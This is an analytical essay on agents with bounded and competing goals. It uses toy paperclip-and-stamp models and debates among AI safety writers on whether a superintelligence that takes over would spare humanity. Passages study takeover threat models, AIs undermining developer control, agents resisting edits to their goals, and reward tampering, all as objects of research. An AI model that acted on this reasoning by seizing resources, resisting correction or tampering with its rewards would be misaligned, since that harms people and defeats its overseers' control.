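The computer scientist Marcus Hutter found the same problem in a mathematical model of an ideal agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he imagines an agent that earns holidays by working. The number of days off is the square of the number of days worked in a row, so ten days of work earn a hundred days off. A day of work is worth 0 and a day of holiday is worth 1. An agent that knows it will live for 110 days should work for the first ten and rest for the other hundred. Repeatedly working two days and taking four off would give it only about seventy-three days of holiday. But an agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working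 another day, so it works forever and scores zero, the worst possible result.

Economists met the problem earlier, in theories of how much a society should save. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, discusses what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". In this paradox, a planner counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they live, and the population grows forever. Saving now allows a splurge later, but more people can enjoy it the longer the planner waits, so the planner postpones it forever.

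Koopmans also found that a best plan exists if the planner gives equal weight to each generation, whatever its size. An agent can therefore care as much about the distant future as about today without falling into the trap, which also requires that the gain from waiting never run out.

Waiting forever is not rational, because it is worse than any plan to wait a certain number of years and then spend. But none of those plans is best, since waiting a little longer is always better. An agent that asks each year only whether one more year would help will therefore never spend. It would do better to pick a year in advance and bind itself to spend then, even though a later year would have been better. When that year came, it would wish it had not bound itself. *The philanthropist's paradox* makes the same point about a donor in a similar position.

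### What ends the delay

An end date for everything solves the problem, as it did when the agent made its stamps in year 50, but a deadline for the paperclips alone may not. Suppose the agent must make the paperclips by year 43 or not at all, while the stamps still come in year 50. The ten units that the paperclips take in year 43 would otherwise grow enough to make about 19.5 stamps in year 50. Those stamps are worth slightly less than the paperclips' 20 points, so the agent makes the paperclips. If the deadline is year 42, the agent would have to give up 21.4 stamps, so it lets the deadline pass. When every stamp adds the same value and the stamps come long enough after the deadline, the deadline makes the agent give up a goal it would otherwise have met late.

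Discounting means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. If the agent discounts both goals by 12% a year, eleven stamps next year are worth 11/1.12, or about 9.8 stamps today. That is less than the ten it could have now, so it spends everything immediately and makes ten paperclips and ninety stamps. If it discounts by 5%, next year's eleven stamps are worth about 10.5, and it keeps waiting. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* recommends that donors follow the same rule, giving early to causes whose discount rate is higher than the return on investment and late to the others.

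An agent may discount future rewards because it might not survive to receive them. Hutter treats a fixed chance of survival in each period as a discount on future rewards, though he dislikes having to choose the rate, since any choice introduces an arbitrary time scale. With a return of 10%, waiting a year turns ten units into eleven, so waiting yields more on average as long as the chance of losing everything that year is below one in eleven, about 9.1%.

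Below that level, an agent with linear stamps keeps waiting, although it will almost certainly lose everything before it makes a single paperclip. At a 5% risk, for example, it has less than an 8% chance of still having anything after fifty years. But if it does, it will have about 11,700 units, so its average holding is around 900, nine times what it started with.

In *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, Rendall (2018) denies that people who gave the future equal weight would get trapped in endless saving. He thinks their real difficulty is that they can't foresee the end of the world. The agent has a similar difficulty if it knows there will be a last year but not which one.

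Once an agent has so much that more would add nothing, which economists call satiation, it no longer has a reason to wait. *The philanthropist’s paradox* suggests this about a donor who eventually has enough money to solve all the world's problems. Suppose the agent wants at most 500 stamps. Its 100 units grow to about 556 by year 18, which is enough for all the stamps and the ten paperclips, so further growth is useless to it.

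But the agent has no reason to hurry either. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent that doesn't discount is indifferent about which of two equally likely outcomes is delayed, even if it strongly prefers one of them. So in year 18 the agent doesn't care whether it makes the paperclips that year or in a thousand years, though the slightest risk of losing the chance would make it act.

Diminishing returns have nearly the same effect. Suppose the earlier agent, which values paperclips at 0.5 each and its stamps at 20 ln(*s*), will make its stamps in some distant year. Spending ten of its 100 units on paperclips now would leave it with 10% fewer stamps whenever that year comes, a loss of about 2.1 points. The paperclips are worth 5 points, so they are worth making even today. If the agent waits, the loss shrinks because ten units become a smaller fraction of what it has. By year 50 the loss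 is less than 0.02 points. Waiting can never gain the agent more than the original 2.1 points.

The agent has so little to gain by waiting that a small risk is enough to end the delay. If each year brings a 1% chance that the wire supply runs out for good, the agent waits until year 15 and then makes all ten paperclips, however distant the year for the stamps is. The same risk wouldn't hurry the agent that values stamps at 1 each and paperclips at 2. Even in year 49, waiting one more year saves it a whole stamp, while a 1% chance of losing a net gain of 10 points lowers its expected score by only a tenth of a point.

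## Would a weak concern for humans survive beside larger goals?

Writers on AI risk debate a case much like that of the agent that gives a low weight to its goal of ten paperclips. In this case, an AI powerful enough to take over the world cares greatly about something unrelated to people, but also slightly wants humans to survive. That second goal is bounded, because keeping humanity alive takes a limited amount of matter and energy.

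A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would give up very little by sparing humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines one that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its light. Leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would lose it about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, similarly guessed in a comment under Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

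In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would set an AI back mainly by delaying its industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. He expects that delay to lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

The two sides roughly agree on how much the AI would have to give up to help humans. They disagree about whether it would care about humans at all, whether it would care enough to give up even that much, and whether humans would like what it did for them.

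### Cheap but not free

Christiano argued that when so little is at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival decides the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on goals they barely hold, such as showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he expected most of the deaths to come from wars between AIs and similar causes.

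Soares had been writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI can take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, as long as collecting the living things yields more energy than it uses. He compared humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. The remaining horses exist because some people like having them around. Soares agreed that an AI that felt this way about humans would spare them, provided it liked them more than whatever it could build from their atoms.

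Yudkowsky makes his case with Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion. The hole in the shell would take the same share of the AI's income as $77 would of Arnault's fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't because he doesn't want to, and Yudkowsky says the outcome depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky explicitly limits the argument to AIs that don't care about humans.

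An agent that compares marginal values will sacrifice nothing for human survival if it gives survival zero weight, but if the weight is above zero, it will preserve humans when doing so takes little enough from its other goals. The Arnault example therefore refutes the claim that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is big, but it doesn't refute Christiano's claim, which is about an AI that cares slightly about humans.

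Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison closer to his case in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many people care about chimpanzees and work to protect them, and hardly anyone wants them dead, but chimpanzees are still endangered. People also want land and timber, and enough of them care too little about chimpanzees to leave the forest standing. Having plenty of land elsewhere doesn't stop them from destroying the forest, because they can use both.

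The comparison shows that a real concern can lose to other goals, though protecting chimpanzees takes a much larger share of resources than Christiano has in mind. A billionth of the Earth's land is about 15 hectares, and chimpanzees need far more than that. Also, most of the people who clear the forest are not the ones who want to save it. The chimpanzee case is therefore probably a better guide to a world with many AIs, only some of which care about humans, than to a single AI with a weak concern for them.

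### Would the AI care at all?

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving all of alignment, which means getting an AI to want what people intend it to want. Christiano answered him in an exchange that the later post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints at length. He pointed out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and thought it safe to say that they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. Since humans are our only example of a smart mind, he found it odd to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

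He also thought messy preferences made some kindness more likely, because a mind with many unrelated desires has more chances for one of them to be kind. AIs also have sources of kindness that evolution did not provide, since they learn by imitating people and their training rewards them for treating people well.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and our use of empathy to understand others. He expects nothing similar from machine learning. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, since a different kind of mind would have its own list, and many small causes tend to average out. He was more persuaded by the argument that evolution shaped humans while they were still not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training could eventually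 remove its kindness. But he thought this would happen only if kindness were a handicap in training.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people pick up small concerns about all sorts of things, but suspect that this is a human quirk that may come from peer pressure and a tribal past. Their suspicion and Christiano's inference are both guesses based on one species, but his seems better supported because he needs only to show that slight kindness isn't extremely rare. Soares shifted his view slightly during the exchange, coming to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

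Even if the first powerful AIs cared slightly about humans, their successors might not. A commenter on the 2024 post expected small concerns to disappear gradually as AIs competed for resources and built new AIs, because the ones best at seizing resources would leave the most successors. Another replied that an AI with a small concern for humans could do whatever was necessary to keep its power and act on the concern once it was secure. That would help humans now alive only if they survived until then.

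Estimates differ widely. In a later comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough about keeping humans alive to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on it. A reader on Redwood's site put the chance that training would leave an AI with a suitable concern at about 1%.

### How much is a little?

Suppose the AI can reach a billion galaxies, and sparing humans means giving up one of them. If every galaxy is worth 1 point to the AI, it will spare humans only if it values their survival at more than 1 point. An AI that values their survival at a thousandth of a point cares about humans and would spare them if it didn't have to give anything up, but it won't give up a galaxy. It would make the same choice if it could reach more galaxies, like the agent whose stamps were always worth 1 each.

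If the galaxies instead have diminishing returns, so that *n* of them are worth ln(*n*) points, losing one out of a billion lowers the total by only about a billionth of a point. The same weak concern, worth a thousandth of a point, is a million times larger than that loss.

Human survival takes only a billionth of the AI's resources, but whether the AI would give that up therefore depends on what the billionth is worth to it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post made this objection using fruit as an example. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. The commenter thought Greenblatt had assumed, without saying so, that the AI's other goals had diminishing returns.

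Greenblatt denied it. He defined slight caring as being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. In his terms, the commenter had described only a slight preference. By this definition, slight caring is enough to save humanity whenever that takes a smaller share of resources than the AI is willing to give up. But the definition also makes it harder to show that an AI would care slightly.

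The definition also reintroduces diminishing returns for at least one kind of AI, which adds a fixed number of points for human survival to the points it gets from galaxies. If it would give up the same share of its galaxies to keep humans alive however many it had, then a billionth of a large collection must be worth no more to it than a billionth of a small one. This holds if the value of its galaxies grows logarithmically with their number, but not if each galaxy adds the same value.

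Greenblatt's answer works better for an AI whose values aren't only about how matter ends up arranged. He noted that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by how much good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. They object to the killing itself, and that objection needn't weaken as the gain grows. Another commenter thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share this human insensitivity to scale, because the insensitivity would damage the AI's abilities elsewhere.

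Having many small concerns makes the problem harder. Yudkowsky remarks that if Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. For the AI to spare humans, their survival would have to be among its better uses for a billionth of its resources.

Others might give an AI more reason to spare humans by offering it something in return. Christiano and Greenblatt both take seriously the possibility that aliens, or other powerful parties who care about humans, would compensate the AI. Keeping humans alive would then be partly a means to the AI's other goals, and it could have a reason to do so even if it did not care about them.

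### When the price goes up

The estimate of a billionth assumes the AI is patient. If it discounts the future by just 1% a year, a month's delay loses about 0.08% of the value of everything it will ever do, which is over 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons a small concern might not be enough. He also thinks a very capable AI might never get around to such a tiny priority, just as human organisations often neglect theirs.

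Competition also increases what an AI gives up by sparing humans. If all AIs delay their expansion by a few days, together they lose almost nothing. But an AI that delays while its rivals don't could lose a large part of what it would otherwise have won, and Christiano considered this sort of conflict the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A commenter on the 2024 post added that in an all-out race the AIs might heat the planet until the oceans boiled, so saving people would require building huge shelters.

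Humans might also be dangerous to the AI. Soares argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little more energy than the humans' own bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That seems right for an AI already in full control, but one still fighting for control could find the guards much harder to spare. Greenblatt doubts that a very small concern for humans would do much to reduce deaths during the takeover.

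He originally guessed that, after a takeover, industrial expansion had about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, and later raised this to perhaps 35%. He called the original post low-effort and very speculative, so the numbers are best read as his opinion.

### Getting what the AI wants for you

Even a concern for humans strong enough to affect what the AI does could be bad for people. "Keep humans around" is at least as ambiguous as "ten paperclips", and the AI will look for the best way to satisfy its own interpretation. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would use more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, and that storing everyone as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might take only a trillionth of the resources. An AI that counts an upload as a surviving human has no reason to use the extra resources to preserve the Earth.

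Soares disagreed with Christiano, arguing that there are many ways to satisfy the preferences of weaker creatures and that few of them would turn out well for humans. An AI might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and would then have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

The book's supplement also describes an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, and another that counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that small concerns don't stay separate from an agent's other values. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change them first. Giving such a concern more weight wouldn't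 help, and could give the AI more reason to interfere.

Christiano thought this made ordinary kindness sound far more exotic than it is. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. The helper only has to notice that the creatures don't want to die. It doesn't need a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection.

Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, doubted that the concern would keep its meaning as the AI understood the world better. People once cared about the wishes of gods, and many stopped when they no longer believed in them, without feeling any less kind. An AI might similarly conclude that "existing weak agents" was a confused category. Greenblatt found it implausible that humans, at least, would decide on reflection to let people die who wanted to live.

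Christiano has the stronger argument if the AI cares about what people want, since people can object to being edited or uploaded. An AI that merely likes having humans around, as a collector likes stamps, would give their objections no weight.

### AIs that are easy to satisfy

The price would fall to nothing if the AI's other goals could be fully met with resources to spare. Any positive concern for humans would then be enough, but an AI with no such concern would still have no reason to be careful. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be satisfied only once it had a whole galaxy, and that it would start collecting its materials on Earth. (They also doubt that all of a complex AI's goals would be of this kind, and a single unlimited one would be enough to give the leftovers a use.)

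Some researchers want to design AIs whose goals have diminishing returns. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AIs to be very averse to risk and paying them for their work. The proposal from Forethought, the research group where he works, defines risk aversion as diminishing marginal utility. An AI like that would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world. If it took over anyway, it would lose little by sparing humans, though it would still need some reason to do so.

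In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen proposes that developers satisfy an AI's low-cost wants while they still control it. For example, an AI might want high scores on its tasks, which developers can give it at almost no cost. Developers would find a reward that the AI likes about as much as a 99% chance of the low-cost outcome it wants most, and provide that reward as long as nobody catches the AI undermining their control. If the AI's only unintended wants were low-cost ones, it would have no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times the probability it assigns to developers continuing to provide the reward. If it puts that probability at 90%, its chance of success would have to exceed about 89%.

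Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. When Mallen tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus another $5 for finishing the task, and Mallen paid it.

Mallen compares these easily satisfied wants to hunger, which occupies people less once they have eaten. Once the wants were satisfied, an AI's behavior would depend more on whatever else it valued, so a weak wish to help people or a weak wish for power could have more influence. In his example, an AI gets 90% of its motivation from easily satisfied wants and 10% from dangerous ambitions. Satisfying the wants leaves the ambitions as its main motivation, although the AI would still be afraid of losing what satisfies those wants if someone caught it.

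## Do competing goals stop an agent from overpursuing its target?

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and use far more resources on a bounded goal than the goal seems to require. So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how many paperclips it has. A real agent would have to count them, and it might count wrong.

### Counting forever

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After it has made them, it still can't rule out that it miscounted or that its memory of making them is false. Counting again makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded, and nothing else it could do is worth anything to it. So it keeps counting and building better equipment to count with, even if the equipment eventually covers the planet. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives the argument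 with a target of ten.

Asking for at least a million doesn't solve the problem. The AI could then make a few spares in case some were defective, but it could always make one more, and it could count the spares too.

Counting only helps if the agent can act on the result by replacing any missing paperclips. Counting doesn't raise its expected confidence, because a likely good count would raise its confidence slightly and an unlikely bad count would lower it a lot. Bostrom notes in a footnote to his 2012 paper that, in standard models of decision-making, information never has negative value but has no value if it can't affect any decision. An agent that has permanently run out of wire therefore has no reason to count its paperclips, unless it also values certainty for its own sake.

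The agent that wants 32 paperclips stops testing once another action has a higher expected utility. This often happens if the agent also wants stamps.

### What a check costs

Suppose the full set of ten paperclips is worth 100 stamps to the agent. It has just finished making them and thinks there is a 10% chance that the set is defective. Each check uses resources that could have made one stamp, and halves that chance by finding and fixing faults.

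| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Value gained, in stamps | Stamps given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 0.625% | 0.625 | 1 |

The agent checks three times and stops, because a fourth check would lose it more than it gained. It accepts a 1.25% chance of failure that it could have reduced. Caring more about paperclips makes little difference. If the set of paperclips were worth a trillion times as much, the agent would check 43 times instead of three, since each doubling of the value justifies only one more check.

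If the agent wants only paperclips, the last column of the table is all zeros. Every check then gains something and loses nothing, so the agent never stops checking.

An agent that also wants stamps but puts paperclips strictly first doesn't stop either. It considers stamps only when plans tie on paperclips, and plans never tie while any doubt remains, because a plan with one more check always does slightly better. With 100 units, the agent makes its ten paperclips, uses the other ninety units for checks and makes no stamps. Its remaining doubt is less than one in 10²⁸, but it would still use another unit for another check.

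A second goal therefore restrains the agent only if the agent will accept a slightly lower chance of getting its paperclips in return for more stamps. That willingness also led it to give up paperclips altogether when each one took three units of wire. A designer who prevents this by giving paperclips strict priority also removes the willingness to trade that would have kept the agent from overpursuing them.

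### Deadlines and yearly targets

The stamp goal limits the agent's checking only while the agent still wants more stamps. Suppose it wants at most 500 stamps and has 600 units of resources. After making ten paperclips and 500 stamps, it has ninety units left and nothing to spend them on except checking that it has met its goals. It will recount the paperclips and inspect the stamps for defects until it runs out of resources.

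A time limit may work better. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Until she delivers it, she has no reason to hoard resources or improve her own mind, because that would only delay the milk. Afterwards, she might turn the Earth into computers to check that she really had delivered it, because if she hadn't, she could still bring some late.

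If her goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, she has no reason to check once the time is up. Nothing she learns then can change whether she succeeded, so by Bostrom's rule the information has no value to her. The goal therefore needs a limit on time as well as on quantity, and the time limit has to be an actual deadline rather than an instruction to hurry. But a deadline doesn't restrain her before it arrives, so one a century away would offer little protection.

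The problem with the milk example barely weakens Gallow's paper. He gives the example alongside other easy cases, such as an agent that wants only to end its own existence and can do so immediately. These cases show that some agents have no reason to seek power or resources. Gallow says that this does not count against the claim he is examining, that a superintelligence would probably seek them.

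A target that starts afresh each year might also prevent endless checking, because the agent has to protect its future production. Suppose it wants exactly ten million paperclips every year and expects to run for another fifty years. Seizing the Earth's resources would let it count more carefully and raise its chance of success each year by one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that people would resist, defeat the agent and end its production for good. On average, the better counting would add 50 billionths to the number of yearly targets it meets, while the risk of defeat would subtract about a twentieth, a million times as much.

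Next year's paperclips, like the stamps in the earlier example, give the agent something to lose. But they also give it a reason to plan ahead. If there is a 1% chance each year that people will switch it off permanently, it can expect to meet only about 39 of its fifty targets. A takeover that removed this danger would gain it almost eleven more, which far outweighs a one in 1,000 chance of defeat. A yearly target therefore discourages the agent from taking over just to check its count, but may encourage it to take over for other reasons.

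### One goal that is never satisfied

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that having many goals would make an AI want fewer resources. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they compare the wish for oxygen with the wish to improve the world. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen canisters. People might, however, keep improving the world for as long as they saw easy ways to do it. Someone with both wishes can always use more resources, so a satiable preference combined with an insatiable one makes an insatiable set.

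The agent that collects stamps fits this description. With 100 units, it makes ten paperclips, checks them three times and uses the remaining 87 units for stamps. If it gets another million units, it makes another million stamps without making or checking any more paperclips, but it wants the next unit of resources as much as before. Because it also wants stamps, it doesn't cover the planet with counting machines, but it may cover it with stamps.

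Both sides are therefore right about different questions. Competing goals can limit the resources an agent devotes to its paperclips, but not the total it wants, and an unlimited goal removes any limit on that total.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could want everything without having an unlimited goal, if it had one goal that it was never certain it had achieved, or one thing that it wanted to defend forever. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

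These reasons for wanting resources can differ greatly in strength. After ninety checks, the agent that wants only ten paperclips has less than a one in 10²⁸ chance of having failed, so all the resources in the universe could improve its chances by no more than that. It would turn them down to avoid a one in a billion risk of losing the paperclips it has. The stamp collector would accept a 1% risk of losing everything in exchange for a million more units. The strength of a wish to defend something also depends on how likely an attack is. So an AI that is merely unsure of its count should be much easier to deter than one with an unlimited goal, though even a tiny gain would motivate the unsure AI if it risked nothing.

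Bostrom gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence would expand into space even for very small gains. Once it can build probes that copy themselves, it could colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to plan better and build stronger defences. An AI that discounts the future might still expand. A probe launched a hundred million years from now would bring in resources that count for almost nothing today, but what the AI gives up to launch it is discounted by the same factor. Bostrom adds that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

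Gallow argues that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also rejects the reply that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the cost is low is already assuming something about what the agent wants.

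This objection matters most when nobody knows the agent's goals. Gallow studies agents whose desires are chosen at random and finds that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, but not towards acquiring resources. If we know that an agent wants unlimited stamps, we can work out that it will spend a unit on acquiring resources whenever it expects to get more than one unit back.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether an agent would even have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. On a widely held view, an agent has a reason to take a means only if it promotes one of the agent's goals, so Bostrom's argument needs an account of what "promotes" means. Sharadin considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports Bostrom's conclusion.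 In the checking example, though, the agent does seem to have some reason to check a fourth time, since this would make success more likely. It makes a stamp instead because it has a stronger reason to do that.

### Agents that settle for enough

A simpler remedy might be to let the agent stop once it is sure enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested that allowing an AI to be 89 to 95% certain would help. In the earlier example, an agent that accepts 95% certainty would stop after one check, even if it didn't care about stamps. An agent that looks for a good enough result, not necessarily the best one, is called a satisficer.

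In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that such an agent might not stay a satisficer. In his example, the agent's target is an expected nine paperclips, so it is enough for it to be 90% sure that it has built ten. If reaching the target takes a complicated plan and the agent can rewrite its own program, it can easily turn itself into a maximiser, an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and let the maximiser do the planning. The maximiser will do at least as well on average, unless other agents penalise it for being one.

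A commenter, BruceyB, illustrated this with a game show. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers her nine and, if she refuses, ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected total to exactly nine. She can therefore reach her target only by turning herself into a maximiser.

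Another commenter asked why a satisficer that could already expect to reach its target would bother to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not. This supports a weaker claim than the one in his title. When both options are good enough, the agent has no preference between them, so its choice depends on how its designers told it to break ties. Armstrong titled a later post *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

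His argument doesn't apply to the agent with paperclips and stamps, because that agent is already a maximiser. It makes only ten paperclips, but it would take any available increase in its total value. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected ten, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer, but an agent that sees no value in paperclips beyond the tenth would much rather have nine for certain. When a commenter proposed redefining satisficers in a similar way, Armstrong answered that this was "just a utility maximiser with a bounded utility function."

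The agent also would not want to become a pure paperclip maximiser, because a hundred paperclips would score only 20 points, while its present plan scores 110.

Armstrong's argument does apply if designers give an agent two good-enough targets instead of two weights. Suppose the agent will settle for an expected nine paperclips and eighty stamps. A commenter thought several targets would block the argument, because maximising one thing could ruin the others. Armstrong replied that the targets can be combined by measuring how far the agent is above each one and counting only the smaller surplus. An agent maximising that smaller surplus wouldn't sacrifice the stamps for the paperclips. But with 100 units of resources, each enough for one item, it might make fifteen paperclips and eighty-five stamps, and it would want more resources to increase both. The original agent could have stopped with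 eleven units unspent.

Later researchers have tried to design agents that don't maximise at all. The simplest goal in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* is to make the expected value of some variable equal to a set number. Once the expected value matches that number, the agent has no reason to raise it. But the actual result can still miss the target. An agent with a target of ten paperclips could accept an even chance of making twenty or none, because the expected value is still ten.

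A satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work. One of Armstrong's commenters considered this the real danger, because the maximiser might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had what it wanted. An agent that cares only about having at least ten paperclips has no reason to switch the maximiser off, provided the ten are safe, but the agent that also wants stamps does, because the maximiser would use up wire that could have become stamps.

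## Would an agent rewrite itself to remove the goal?

An agent that can edit its own program could delete its paperclip goal. The agent that wants paperclips and stamps declined to become a pure paperclip maximiser because, by its present values, the result was worse than its current plan. The usual argument is that it would also refuse to delete the paperclip goal, for the same reason.

### Judging the change by present goals

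The best-known early version of the argument is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He expected almost every self-improving system to protect its utility function from modification, unless its designers took explicit steps to counteract this. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The change is a disaster by the agent's original values, because everything it does afterwards works against the books. A later blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), applies the idea to a chess player, which should resist losing its goal of playing well if it would then play less often.

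Bostrom calls an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to keep them. It doesn't need to be attached to its goals or want to stay the same. The argument covers only final goals, since a sensible agent changes its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom thinks that for software agents, goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival, because such an agent might not mind losing one copy of itself if another copy carried on with the same goals.

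The argument depends on which goals the agent uses to judge the change. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep the paperclip goal.

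### Removing one goal out of several

The argument also applies to an agent with several goals. Suppose an agent with utility function *U* considers changing to another function, which would lead it to choose some plan *b*. If *b* is already available, the agent can follow it without changing itself, and its current best plan scores at least as high on *U* as *b* does. So as long as the available plans and their results stay the same, removing a goal can't raise the agent's expected utility.

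In the example with 100 units and a weight of 2, if the agent keeps its paperclip goal, it makes ten paperclips and ninety stamps, for 110 points. If it removed the goal, it would make a hundred stamps, worth 100 points under its present function, so it keeps the goal.

The altered agent would see nothing wrong with the result. Its function scores a hundred stamps at 100, but ten paperclips and ninety stamps at only 90. If someone offered to restore the old goal, it would refuse for the same reason the original agent refused to delete it. But the altered agent doesn't exist yet when the decision is made, so the original agent decides using its own function.

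The more a goal changes what an agent does, the more strongly the agent protects it. With a weight *w* above 1, the agent loses 10(*w* − 1) points if the goal is removed. The agent with a weight of 2 would use up to ten units of resources to stop a programmer from deleting its paperclip goal, while an agent with a weight of 1.01 would use at most a tenth of a unit.

The agent also has little reason to protect the exact weight. If it cut the weight from 2 to 1.5, it would still make ten paperclips and ninety stamps, so it would lose something only if circumstances changed. If each paperclip took 1.8 units, an agent with a weight of 2 would still make ten, but an agent with a weight of 1.5 would make none. The second agent would score 100 by the original function instead of 102. An agent that is uncertain how many units each item will take in the future therefore has a reason to keep its weights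 as they are, but perhaps only a slight one.

### A formal version and its assumptions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent and its environment take turns. With each action, the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will use from the next step on, which can always be the one it already has. Each step earns between 0 and 1 points, and later points count for less.

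What the agent does to itself depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing so.

| Type of agent | Whose goals score the future? | Does it foresee how a change would affect its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at the time | Not necessarily | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | No | Doesn't care whether it changes itself |
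| Realistic | Those it has now | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example of the hedonistic type is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the program expects a total utility of 10, the most it could get, without winning another game. A program of the realistic type would leave the bug alone, because it would foresee that it would play worse chess after the change.

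Everitt and colleagues proved that every version a realistic agent turns itself into will keep choosing the actions that are best by the original utility function. This holds for all of the agent's best policies, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one best policy involves no self-modification.

They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, since the agents use those goals to evaluate everything. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions explicit. The agent must know what each self-modification would do. Its observations must depend on its actions in the world and not on its goals, so nobody can read the goals and react to them. Its utility must not depend on which goals it has, and storing a goal must take no resources. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program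 tampering with the board software to make it report wins.

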